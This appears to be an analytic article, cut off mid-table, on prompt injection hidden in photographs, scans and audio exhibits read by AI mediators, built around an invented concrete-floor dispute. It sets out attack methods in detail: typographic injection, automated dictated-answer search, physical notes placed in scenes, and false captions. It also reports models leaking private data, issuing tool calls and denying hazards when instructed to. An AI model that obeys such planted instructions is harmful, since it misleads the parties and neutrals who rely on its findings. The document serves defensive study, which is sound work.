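# Instructions hidden in images, scans and audio evidence read by AI mediators

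## How a multimodal model reads an exhibit

An AI mediator is a language model that summarises the parties' submissions in a dispute, weighs them or proposes an outcome, either alone or for a human neutral. The term also covers models that do similar work in arbitration and in court, such as the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator. Parties usually support their claims with exhibits, many of which are photographs, scanned pages or recordings. To process these directly, an AI mediator must be multimodal, meaning that it accepts images or sound as well as text.

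A party who submits an exhibit can place an instruction in it meant for the model, not the people in the case. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The instruction may be legible words or a perturbation, a small computed change to pixels or sound that people hardly notice but that alters the model's output. The mediator's operator can sanitize the exhibit by changing or replacing it before the model reads it, so that the instruction stops working. However, small details often matter in evidence, and sanitizing may destroy them along with the instruction.

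In an invented dispute, a builder poured a concrete floor for a small warehouse, the floor cracked, and the owner has refused to pay the last invoice. The owner submits a photograph of a faint crack running out from a column. The builder submits a scanned page of the foreman's handwritten site diary, which records that the owner's site manager ordered the pour on a morning when the foreman wanted to wait. The builder also submits a thirty-second voicemail from the site manager about the pour, and the parties disagree on whether he was giving an order or asking a question. The mediator has to work out how serious the crack is and who was responsible for the timing.

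### From photograph to tokens

Before the model receives an image, software shrinks it if it exceeds the model's limits, so the owner's photograph may not arrive at its original size. The limits depend on how the model divides images up. Anthropic cuts an image into patches of 28 by 28 pixels and counts each patch as one visual token (a token is the unit in which a language model takes its input). According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, its newer Claude models accept up to 4,784 visual tokens per image and 2,576 pixels on the longer edge, while its older ones accept up to 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and lets the developer choose a level of detail. Suppose the slab photograph measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels and the crack is three pixels wide. The two companies' rules then give the following results.

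| Model and setting | Size after resizing (pixels) | Patches | Width of the crack (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, original detail | 4,000 × 3,000 | 11,750 | 3 |
| Claude, newer models | 2,212 × 1,659 | 4,740 | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high detail | about 1,830 × 1,370 | up to 2,500 | 1.4 |
| Claude, older models | 1,269 × 952 | 1,564 | just under 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 384 | 192 | 0.4 |

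A faint line less than half a pixel wide blends into the concrete around it. An operator who chooses low detail to save money may therefore lose the owner's evidence even without an attack. GPT-6 Astra keeps images at their original size unless the developer requests a different one.

The diary page runs into the same limits. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Both edges are short enough for the older Claude models, but the page needs 2,145 visual tokens, too many for those models, so the software reduces it to 924 by 1,307. Anthropic warns that resizing and heavy JPEG compression can make text harder to read. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* advises developers to use original detail for tiny or handwritten text and for poor scans, which describes many site diaries.

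Neither company's models process image metadata, the fields that record such things as the date and the camera. The models therefore don't receive an instruction placed in those fields, or the time stamp that might show when the owner took the picture. Google's *Media resolution* lists settings at which its Gemini models receive a PDF's stored text along with an image of each page. The stored text can differ from what a person sees on the page, so text hidden in a court filing can reach the model this way. Google also allots 560 tokens to a PDF page and 1,120 to an ordinary image by default, so the builder's choice of file format can change how much detail the model sees in the diary.

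Once the image has its final size, a neural network called a vision encoder turns its pixels into vectors, or lists of numbers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the encoder flattens each patch into a row of values and converts the row into a vector. Later layers update each vector with information from the other patches, so the vector for a piece of the crack also reflects the column beside it. A projector then maps the results into the same kind of vector that the language model uses for words. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reading illegible text, calls the sequence of encoder, projector and language model the standard recipe.

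*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open model from Google, converts an image into tokens. An image of 896 by 896 pixels is divided into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. The system averages neighbouring patches to produce a 16 by 16 grid of 256 visual tokens, which it inserts in the prompt. Each token covers an area of 56 by 56 pixels. A hairline crack fills a small part of that area, and whether the token preserves it depends on how much weight the encoder's training gave to such features.

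In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe an open Swiss model with a different design. It replaces each block of 16 by 16 pixels with one code from a fixed list of 131,072, much as a text model replaces a word with its number in a vocabulary. Markers show the start and end of the image and the end of each row of codes. Because the list of codes is finite, fine differences can disappear. When Xu and colleagues compared this scheme with one that uses four times as many tokens per image, it lost the most pixel accuracy on charts and diagrams, medical images and documents. They also mention a version of Gemma 4 that has no separate encoder and projects raw patches straight into the language model.

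### From recording to tokens

A voicemail can reach the language model as a transcript made by another program. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in their AudioHijack paper, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, that such a pipeline loses acoustic information. That loss could matter a good deal in the slab case, because "you're pouring today" may be an order or a question depending on the speaker's tone.

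Newer systems encode the sound directly. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes how one of them works. The software resamples the recording to 16,000 measurements per second and computes a spectrogram from 25-millisecond slices taken every 10 milliseconds. The spectrogram charts how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. An audio encoder then condenses the chart into one vector for roughly every 160 milliseconds, so the thirty-second voicemail becomes about 188 vectors. Chen, Wang and colleagues call this the continuous-feature scheme because each vector can take any value.

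The alternative is to use discrete tokens. Apertus 1.5 assigns one of 4,096 codes to each fortieth of a second, so the voicemail becomes 1,200 tokens. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a hybrid model that uses 25 continuous vectors and 25 discrete tokens for each second of sound, as two separate streams.

Direct encoding keeps more of a recording than the words, but not all of it. Google's *Audio understanding* notes that Gemini can interpret sounds such as sirens and birdsong, but that it reduces the audio quality and merges all channels into one. Merging has little effect on a single-channel voicemail, but if a site meeting was recorded with each speaker on a separate channel, it would remove the clearest record of who was talking.

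### One sequence for evidence and instructions

By this stage the operator's prompt, the parties' written arguments and all three exhibits are in a single sequence of vectors, and the model computes its answer from the whole sequence. Developers insert special markers to show which parts come from the operator, a user or an outside document, and they train models to give each part the right amount of authority. But nothing in the computation enforces the distinction. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practices that "do not create a hard security boundary."

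In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well the markers work. They wrapped identical passages in different markers and trained simple classifiers (probes) to detect from a model's internal state which marker a passage carried. When they applied the probes to a conversation about gardening, passages in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers and 85% when every passage was marked as the user's. The style of the text therefore outweighed its label. The same measure predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about the source of the text and 70% where they measured the most. These experiments used text, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that an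 instruction in a photograph or voicemail can cause the same confusion.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) analyzes mathematically how well an ideal observer could tell, from a model's internal state alone, whether a piece of input came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted inputs are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of internal states that the two sources produce. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap, so the observer can be certain only when there is no overlap. Text from the two sources always overlaps somewhat at the input, because a word such as "pour" has the same vector in the operator's prompt as in the builder's letter.

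The argument is weaker for exhibits. Apertus 1.5 reserves a separate block of codes for images, so a model of that kind could tell an image token from a word without error at the input. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the states overlap in the deeper layers, where information from different tokens has mixed. Their theorem also excludes systems whose design enforces separation, for example by running trusted and untrusted material through separate encoders or by letting an outside program make decisions about tools. An outside program can stop a mediator from sending an e-mail, but it helps much less with the mediator's main product, a finding, which has to depend on the exhibits if they are to count as evidence.

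Even if the mediator recognises the source of the words, it must still report the diary's order to pour and draw conclusions from it without treating it as a command to itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem and adds that separation alone is unlikely to be enough, since hostile data can still mislead a system that follows no outside instructions.

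In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that text in an image does not necessarily override a user's explicit request. They suggest that models may be trained less to follow instructions in images than in text, and may therefore treat words in a picture as data. That would be a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that gets around it.

### The submitting party as attacker

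Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model should treat as data, so that the model follows them. It differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and tries to obtain something the model's safety training forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. Chen, Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by how much of the input the attacker controls. A jailbreaker typically controls everything the model receives from the user, while the attacker in an indirect injection is a third party who controls only the data and has to work around someone else's request. They also observe that the resulting answer may comply with every safety policy and still do harm. For example, safety training would not teach a model to refuse to report that the crack is cosmetic.

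A dispute fits this pattern with some changes. The submitting party controls the exhibit but not the mediator's prompt, the other side's exhibits or the software that prepares the files. It wants a favourable finding, and a crash or nonsense output would backfire by prompting someone to inspect the file. The owner might want the model to call the crack structural. The builder might want it to treat the diary as reliable and the voicemail as a clear order. Either result would look like ordinary reasoning about the evidence.

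A disputant needs only to steer the model's answer, which is in one respect easier than what much of the security research attempts. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tried to make models issue exact commands to other software, where a single spelling mistake can cause failure, and they remark that steering an answer in some direction is comparatively easy. Low success rates in tests that require exact commands are therefore weak reassurance for a mediator.

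An attack also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the model's internal weights to compute a perturbation, while in a black-box attack the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues assume white-box access, reasoning that many developers publish their models or close variants of them. Chen, Tsai and colleagues assume black-box access, which is what attackers usually have to a commercial model. A party who knows which commercial model the mediator uses can test an attack on it before filing. Otherwise, the party can build the attack on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the mediator's model.

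Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker specified. This rate depends heavily on the test. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent a model images with no accompanying text, so the hidden instruction had no other request to compete with. Chen, Tsai and colleagues required a specific, legitimate user request. Their test is closer to mediation, where the model always has a task. Tests of a mediator should also include the exhibit without the hidden instruction, because the model might have found for the same party anyway.

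The slab dispute also differs from most research on hidden instructions, where the attack has to escape the notice of a user with no particular reason to be suspicious. The builder has money at stake and may receive a copy of the owner's photograph, enlarge it, ask for the original file from the phone or pay an expert to examine it.

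## Printed words added to photographs and scans

Typographic injection is prompt injection through readable words in an image. The simplest form requires only photo-editing software. The owner of the cracked floor could type a line addressed to the AI mediator across the top of the slab photograph, or the builder could add one to the margin of the diary page before filing the scan. Words that were already in the scene when someone took the photograph raise different problems, because the file is genuine.

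The weakness is older than chat models that accept pictures. According to *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues found in 2021 that words laid over an image mislead CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies a picture by matching it with written descriptions. A written label could only make CLIP misidentify an object, because CLIP doesn't follow instructions, but a chat model can also obey the words. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, credits the idea to earlier blog posts, among them a 2023 beginner's guide by Daniel Timbrell whose title includes "invisibility cloaks" and "cannibalistic adverts".

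Zhu tested two commands printed on a photograph of a tiger, one to give a greeting instead of a description and the other to describe a cat. Every model could read the words when asked. The smaller ones ignored both commands, two larger ones obeyed the first, and only GPT-4 and GPT-4o obeyed both. Their skill at following instructions, which made them useful, also exposed them to the attack.

### Reading a command and obeying it

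Newer models often read a printed command without obeying it. Liu and colleagues took 191 documents, each paired with a question, and inserted the same commands in either typed text or page images. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, included a warning not to trust the document. One command was to add a marker after the answer. In typed text, five of the six models obeyed it 65% to 94% of the time. In page images, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still obeyed it 47% of the time, but the other models' rates were about 5% or lower. Because the drop is so large, *Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes converting untrusted text to images as a defence.

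The models ranked differently when the command was to replace the whole answer with a fixed phrase. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, followed this command in 78% of page images, while the other five models followed it in at most 1.1%. A model that rarely follows one kind of command may therefore still follow another.

Some commands failed even though the model could read them. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini to copy out the marker command, it did so for 91% of the page images, but it obeyed the command in only 38%. GPT-5-nano copied out the command for 52% and obeyed it in none. Gemini's rate of obeying the command rose to 100% when the user's typed request permitted it to do so. An operator who tells a mediator to apply the terms printed in a contract may come close to giving that permission.

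The protection also depends on how the command is presented. When the researchers put the command on its own page and made it refer to the question, Qwen added the marker more than half the time, up from a few per cent. An attacker could easily fit such a page into a long scanned bundle. Letting the attacker try eight wordings per document eliminated most of the difference between text and images for Qwen, and for Gemini on the marker and formatting commands, but not for GPT-5-nano.

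Liu and colleagues then tested where Qwen stores a command by blocking the rest of the sequence from drawing on the tokens at the command's position. With typed text, the rate at which Qwen added the marker fell from 91% to zero, but with page images it fell only from 53% to 47%, because the vision encoder had already mixed the command into the tokens for the rest of the page. This suggests that an operator cannot reliably remove a printed command by discarding its tokens after encoding, and must instead change the pixels before encoding.

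### Dictating the answer

A party with money at stake would look for wording that works. In Repeat-After-Me, Chen, Tsai and colleagues automated that search. They gave each model a scanned document and a question about it from DocVQA, a public collection of such questions. The attacker could only add one line of text to the image.

The attack had two harmful goals, with 100 test cases for each. The first was to extract a particular private detail about an invented person, such as a health condition. The system prompt contained the person's details and asked the model not to reveal them. The second was to trigger a tool call, a structured command that another program carries out, such as one to pay a bill. The system prompt allowed the call only if the user's request explicitly required it, and an attempt counted as a success only if the model produced the exact function name and arguments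 in its own tool-call format.

Earlier written injections described a new task and tried to persuade the model to do it. Repeat-After-Me supplies the opening of the attacker's desired answer and asks the model to begin with it. The model doesn't have to abandon the user's question, since it can produce the dictated words and then answer. A language model also chooses each word based on the words before it, so once it has started a sentence that leads to a secret, it is likely to continue with the secret. Chen, Tsai and colleagues also suggest that a described task works only if the model reads it, recognises it as an instruction and follows it instead of the typed request, while a dictated opening may depend less on those steps.

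The search then improves the wording over up to 50 rounds. In each round, one language model proposes 32 versions, the target model responds to each, and another model scores the responses. The best version becomes the starting point for the next round.

| Model | Tool calls, best earlier method | Tool calls, dictated answer without search | Tool calls, full attack | Private data, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
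| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 32% | 85% | 99% |

On three open models, the full attack succeeded in 85% to 100% of the tool-call cases and 82% to 100% of the private-data cases. Across all six models, dictating the answer raised the average tool-call rate from 8.7% to 31.7% before any search. Dictation alone did little against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, where nearly all the gain came from the search. A successful attack on Claude took a median of 17 rounds, or more than 500 trial images, which is a real expense but would be small compared with the cost of a warehouse floor.

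The attack can also work on prompts and models that the attacker has not tried. When Chen, Tsai and colleagues moved finished lines of text onto different documents and asked different questions, the lines still triggered the exact tool call in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini. Images developed against Claude succeeded in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. These rates are lower than in the main test, but a party needs to succeed only once.

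A disputant submits written arguments as well as images, and instructions typed in the text can reinforce those printed in an image. Researchers simulated OpenClaw, an AI agent, in a public chat channel and tried to make it overwrite one of its own configuration files, although its prompt warned against following outside instructions. Typed messages alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases against Gemini. Adding an image raised the success rate to 90% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini. One image and one message also made a real OpenClaw agent download and run a malicious script.

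All these tests delivered the image as part of the user's message. Chen, Tsai and colleagues expect the attack to work less well if the image arrives as the output of a tool, because developers train models to give tool outputs less authority. They did not test this, but a mediator's operator could deliver exhibits this way. The simple defences they tried had uneven results, and no single defence brought the attack's success rate close to zero on all three commercial models.

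### Size, contrast, position and damage

Chen, Tsai and colleagues normally placed the injected text at the top of the image, in high-contrast letters sized to fill one line. Changing one feature at a time had very different effects on the three models.

| Appearance of the injected line | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual form | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| In the centre | 18% | 0% | 63% |
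| On the left | 1% | 14% | 36% |
| On the right | 7% | 6% | 45% |
| In 8-pixel letters | 7% | 5% | 76% |
| With almost no contrast | 0% | 0% | 77% |

In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) tested four older models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Large 3 and the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B. They printed 1,000 requests for harmful content on plain backgrounds and told the models to follow the instructions in the image. This was a jailbreak test in which the models had no other task, and the three commercial models had their guardrails off. The overall rates are therefore a poor guide to mediation, but the changes between conditions show what makes printed words effective.

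Instructions written in six-pixel letters, in an image 1,024 pixels wide, succeeded between 0.3% and 24% of the time. The rates rose quickly with letter size and levelled off once letters reached 10 to 12 pixels, at roughly 7% for GPT-4o and 75% for Mistral. Moderate blur, added noise and halved contrast made little difference. Heavy blur cut Claude's rate from 18% to 0.7% but left Mistral's at 27%. Turning the text by 30 degrees halved Mistral's rate and had no effect on GPT-4o's. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe Claude as less affected by rotation, although its rate also roughly halved, from 18% to 8.3%.

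These thresholds matter for the slab photograph because shrinking it can obscure the crack more than an added instruction. GPT-6 Astra's low-detail setting reduces the crack to less than half a pixel, but letters 80 pixels tall in the original, less than 3% of the picture's height, would still be about 10 pixels tall. The owner can also use larger letters to keep the words legible, whereas the crack's size is fixed.

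Shrinking page images weakens an attack whose letters stay the same size. When Liu and colleagues widened their page images from 704 to 1,280 pixels, Qwen obeyed the replacement command more often, by over 25 percentage points. But the coarsest images also worsened Qwen's answers to ordinary questions, which scored 42.2 for overlap with the correct answer, compared with 48.7 at the usual settings.

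Large letters help the model read the command but also help the opposing party notice it. Nagaraja and colleagues measured this trade-off on GPT-4 Turbo, again with no competing task. Bright purple text succeeded in 73% to 100% of attempts, depending on the wording. When they coloured the text to match its surroundings, the best version succeeded in 64%, and blending it in pixel by pixel reduced success to 10% at most. Among stronger models, text with almost no contrast never worked on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 in the Repeat-After-Me tests, but Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it nearly as often as bold text. With Gemini as the mediator, the builder might miss a line in the owner's photograph that the model follows.

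### Commands without words

A picture can also carry a command without containing any text. In NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI*, the company's red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, showed this with picture puzzles. Images of a printer, a person waving and a globe led a model to write a program that prints "Hello, world". A cat next to a document produced the Unix command `cat`, which displays a file, and a bin next to a document produced a command to delete a file.

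NVIDIA attributes the result to newer models representing pictures and words in the same vector space, where a picture of a stop sign lies close to the word "stop". Developers also train these models to solve visual puzzles. A filter that searches an image for suspicious words would find nothing to remove.

NVIDIA shows these attacks in videos and reports no success rates, so we know only that they can work. They probably matter less to mediation than to agents that run code, because icons can easily express "delete a file" but not "treat the voicemail as an order". A reader would also question a row of cartoons in a foreman's diary.

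### Misreporting what a picture shows

The closest case to a false finding about a crack comes from medical research. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) gave four models CT scans, skin photographs and other images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The injected instruction told the model to describe the organ and say it looked healthy. GPT-4o missed 22% of the lesions without the instruction and 89% with it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate rose from 17% to 57%. Claude 3 Opus and Reka Core also missed far more lesions with the instruction.

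These rates combine three methods: typing the instruction into the prompt, printing it on the image and printing it on the previous image. Printing it on the previous image did less harm overall, but it is still relevant to a dispute because it would let one of the owner's photographs influence how the model describes the next. Printing the instruction faintly weakened the attack on both Claude models but not on GPT-4o or Reka Core. All four models date from 2024, and they missed many lesions even without an attack.

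Zhu's main experiment isolated the effect of words printed on the image. The open model LLaVA-Next-72B chose the correct breed from four options for 91% of 500 photographs of cats and dogs. Zhu then added faint text telling the model to name a particular wrong breed. It did so for up to 38% of the photographs when the text changed each colour value by no more than 8 levels out of 255, and for up to 77% when the limit was 32 levels.

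A false statement can mislead a model even if it contains no instruction. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) laid false captions over surgical videos. In ten clips with visible bleeding, a caption denying it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77% and Qwen 2.5-VL's from 100% to 42%. In ten clips without bleeding, a caption asserting it reduced Gemini's accuracy from 90% to 67% and Qwen's from 70% to 3%. The samples are small, but they suggest that printed words can make a model report a nonexistent defect as well as miss a real one.

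The researchers also asked the models to record the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before reaching a conclusion. The captions made these observations less accurate too, especially for flow and amount. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack disrupts perception rather than only overriding the final answer. Another possible explanation is that the models wrote observations to suit the conclusion the caption supplied. Either way, a mediator could make a false finding about the crack and give detailed reasons that all support it.

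Captions are harder to exclude than commands. If the owner draws an arrow on the photograph and writes "structural crack" beside it, that is ordinary advocacy, and a rule against following instructions in exhibits would not exclude it.

### From tool calls to findings

An attack can bias a finding without producing exact wording, so success rates for tool calls are an indirect guide to that risk. In Repeat-After-Me, private-data attacks counted as successful if the answer contained the target detail. They succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases on the commercial models, compared with 47% to 85% for exact tool calls. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the results are consistent with the idea that attacks are easier when they don't require exact output.

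A finding should rest on the whole file, and the builder's diary still contradicts the owner's photograph after the owner has tampered with the photograph. The replacement test by Liu and colleagues is also somewhat reassuring, since five of six models almost never gave up their answer for the attacker's. But the attacker's answer was a fixed phrase announcing that the model was under attack, which no sensible answer to the question would contain. A plausible sentence about the crack would conflict much less with the mediator's task. Liu and colleagues also used two set wordings in that test and did not search for better ones.

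Experiments that use models as judges are closer to mediation. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, to score how well 500 generated images matched the requests behind them. Of the manipulations tested, printing the request on the image raised scores most consistently, and it misled every model in all five image categories. Similar manipulations also swayed the models when they chose the better of two images, a task that resembles weighing one party's exhibit against the other's. The added words were descriptions and labels, not commands to award a high score.

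Translucent text had less effect in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, where Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) laid the requested description over images. With LLaVA-1.5-7B as the judge, scores rose by 7.9 points out of 100 under one scoring method and by about one point or less under the other five. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they rose by less than a point under every method. Both are small open models. This paper and the earlier *Fooling the LVLM Judges* tested how judges rate the match between a picture and a description, and neither tested them on a file of conflicting evidence.

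An explicit command to a judge can have a much larger effect, at least in typed text. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a typed instruction to award top marks raised essay grades by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and by as much as 16. The grading prompt had no protection against injection, and the results from page images suggest that the same words in a photograph would often have a smaller effect. Even a much smaller shift could decide a close dispute, which may arise when a mediator has to judge from one photograph whether a faint crack is structural.

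## Handwriting and words already in the scene

The owner could tape a note to the column before taking the slab photograph, instead of typing a line onto the image afterwards. The builder could write in the margin of the site diary the night before scanning it. In both cases the camera or scanner records what was in front of it, so the file is authentic.

Tests for editing look for changes made to a file after its creation. An examiner might find a patch whose noise or compression differs from its surroundings, or a digital signature that no longer matches the contents. A taped note has the same noise, shadows and perspective as the column behind it, and a camera that signs its files would sign the photo as usual. If the builder obtains the original from the owner's phone, the note will be there too. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines its attacker as someone who places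 text in a scene but never touches the camera or its software.

An authentic file therefore doesn't show that the scene or the diary is authentic. To test the scene, the builder would need other photographs of the floor, a visit to the warehouse or an answer from whoever put up the note. The owner would need to see the diary itself.

Words in a scene can also be there for legitimate reasons. Inspectors chalk marks on concrete, and engineers tag damaged parts. A dated tag on a cracked column might be the best evidence of who noticed the crack and when.

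### Notes in front of a camera

Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *SceneTAP*, planned misleading text to suit its surroundings, which made it less conspicuous and more effective than the same kind of text placed in the centre of the image. On three open models, it produced the attacker's wrong answer in 57% of cases on average, compared with about 40% for centred text and 26% with no attack. On GPT-4o, it succeeded in 34% of cases. Later work used text to give models instructions rather than to cause wrong answers. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs*, reproduces the abstract of one such paper, CHAI, in which misleading signs steered simulated drones and a real robotic vehicle.

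Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed physical tests in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. They printed instructions on everyday objects such as a paper bag, a book and a poster. The attacker knew the name given to the AI system but not what its user would ask. In two simulators, most of the ten models followed the printed instructions in more than 70% of trials, though Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in only 16% to 35%. They then put a camera on a small ground vehicle, asked six of the models to navigate, and found overall attack success rates of 80% to 98%. Changing one condition at a time gave the following results for four of the models.

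| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1 Pro | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre away | 93% | 99% | 96% | 81% |
| 3 metres away | 82% | 89% | 85% | 50% |
| 5 metres away | 36% | 28% | 31% | 5% |
| Seen from 45 degrees | 69% | 70% | 71% | 53% |
| Seen from 60 degrees | 12% | 31% | 9% | 3% |
| At night | 95% | 97% | 91% | 55% |
| Heavy motion blur | 30% | 39% | 55% | 25% |

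The attack is "highly robust" to changes of viewpoint, as Ling and colleagues say, but only up to about 45 degrees. Darkness made little difference. The size of the object carrying the note mattered a great deal in the simulators. In the outdoor one, GPT-4o followed 84% of notes when the object filled 5% of the image and 8% when it filled 3%.

These limits would constrain a party staging an exhibit much less than they constrain someone attacking a vehicle. The vehicle drives past a note at whatever distance and angle its route allows, while the owner can photograph the column straight on from a metre away and file the best of twenty shots. However, a note large enough to work is still easy for the builder to see.

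The success rates may be too high because Ling and colleagues counted a success whenever the output contained the word that the note asked for. A model that did its task and merely quoted the note could therefore count. That was less likely in the navigation tests, where the model had to choose an action from a list. The models also date from 2024, so the rates may differ for newer ones.

Li and colleagues used newer models and a stricter measure. They used Meta smart glasses to take more than 200 images of printed notes in real rooms, and tested 12 models on six tasks. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer met the attacker's goal. In the navigation task, for example, an attack succeeded only if the model gave the wrong direction without attributing it to the note. That condition matters in mediation because a human neutral would be alerted by a finding that openly cited a note on the wall.

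One task resembles the slab dispute. The user asks whether the way ahead is safe, and a note near a hazard such as a staircase tells the model to report no hazard. The last column below gives the success rate for that task in bright light and within two metres. The other columns average over all tasks.

| Model | All tasks, 1 metre | All tasks, 2.5 metres | Hazard denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 67% | 29% | 100% |
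| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 29% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 0% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | 0% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 2% | 23% |

A model with a low average can still have a serious weakness. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the notes but denied the hazard in well over half the photographs. Gemini 3 Flash never denied it but followed 92% of the notes that asked for a negative description of a person. The exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern, because each task had only a few dozen photographs and several of Li and colleagues' results exceed the 60% that their abstract gives as the real-world maximum.

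They also tried notes that a person might overlook, some in Chinese or German and some in fluorescent ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. Neither would suit the owner very well, because the builder can have a foreign phrase translated, and a photograph of a warehouse floor under ultraviolet light would invite questions. Foreign languages can also weaken the attack. In the tests by Ling and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo followed 98% of English notes but only 19% to 24% of those in Chinese, French or Spanish, while GPT-4o's rate fell from 95% to about 88%.

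### How well models read handwriting

The people who planted these notes wanted them to be legible and used print. A site diary is handwritten, often in a hurry, so the first uncertainty is whether the model reads the words correctly.

Current models read ordinary modern handwriting well. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash grade 1,752 handwritten scripts from a Belgian mathematics entrance exam. Its scores correlated with those of human graders at 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The model had to follow derivations, drawings and crossings-out, which is at least as demanding as reading a diary entry.

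Historical documents are harder to transcribe. *METATR* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that includes medieval pages, puts Gemini 3 Pro's character error rate at 28.5% on handwriting and 17.6% on print. Claude Opus 4.5 came second on handwriting, at 31.2%. Generative History, a historian's newsletter, gives a more favorable assessment. Its post *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* rates the same Gemini model on par with expert human typists. The follow-up, *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, puts the remaining errors at four or five a page, excluding capitals and punctuation, and warns that a wrong number or name can still be fatal. In a diary, that might be the time of the pour or the name of the person who ordered it.

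The kind of error matters as much as the number. Most of Gemini's mistakes in the newsletter's tests were corrections of the writer's spelling and punctuation. *WildHandBench* (2026) measures a broader class of "prior-driven" errors, in which the model outputs likely text instead of what is on the page. When the page is very hard to read, a model can invent text entirely. In *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026), researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro legal manuscripts in Latin, and in nine cases it produced text that appears nowhere in the manuscript.

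Suppose the foreman wrote "told now to pour". A model that favours familiar phrases could change one letter and read it as "told not to pour". Without any attack, the builder's main evidence would become evidence for the owner.

A model that misreads a planted note may make it harmless by garbling the verdict requested in it, or may make a scrawled instruction effective by reading it as a clear sentence. The model could even fill an illegible patch with a plausible command that nobody wrote, which is a good reason for someone to look at the page before accusing the builder of planting a message. There appear to be no published figures on how often any of these errors happen.

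### Handwritten labels and instructions

Few studies have directly tested handwritten instructions. Ling et al. and Li et al. both printed their notes, and no published experiment seems to compare the same command in handwriting and in print on a current model.

The closest comparison is a test with labels in *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), which uses 1,162 photographs of objects, each with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note beside it. The researchers also made two edited versions of every photograph, one with the note blanked out and one with the same word in a digital font. The model had to choose which of two things the picture showed, for example a clock (the object) or a taxi (the word on the note).

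| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |

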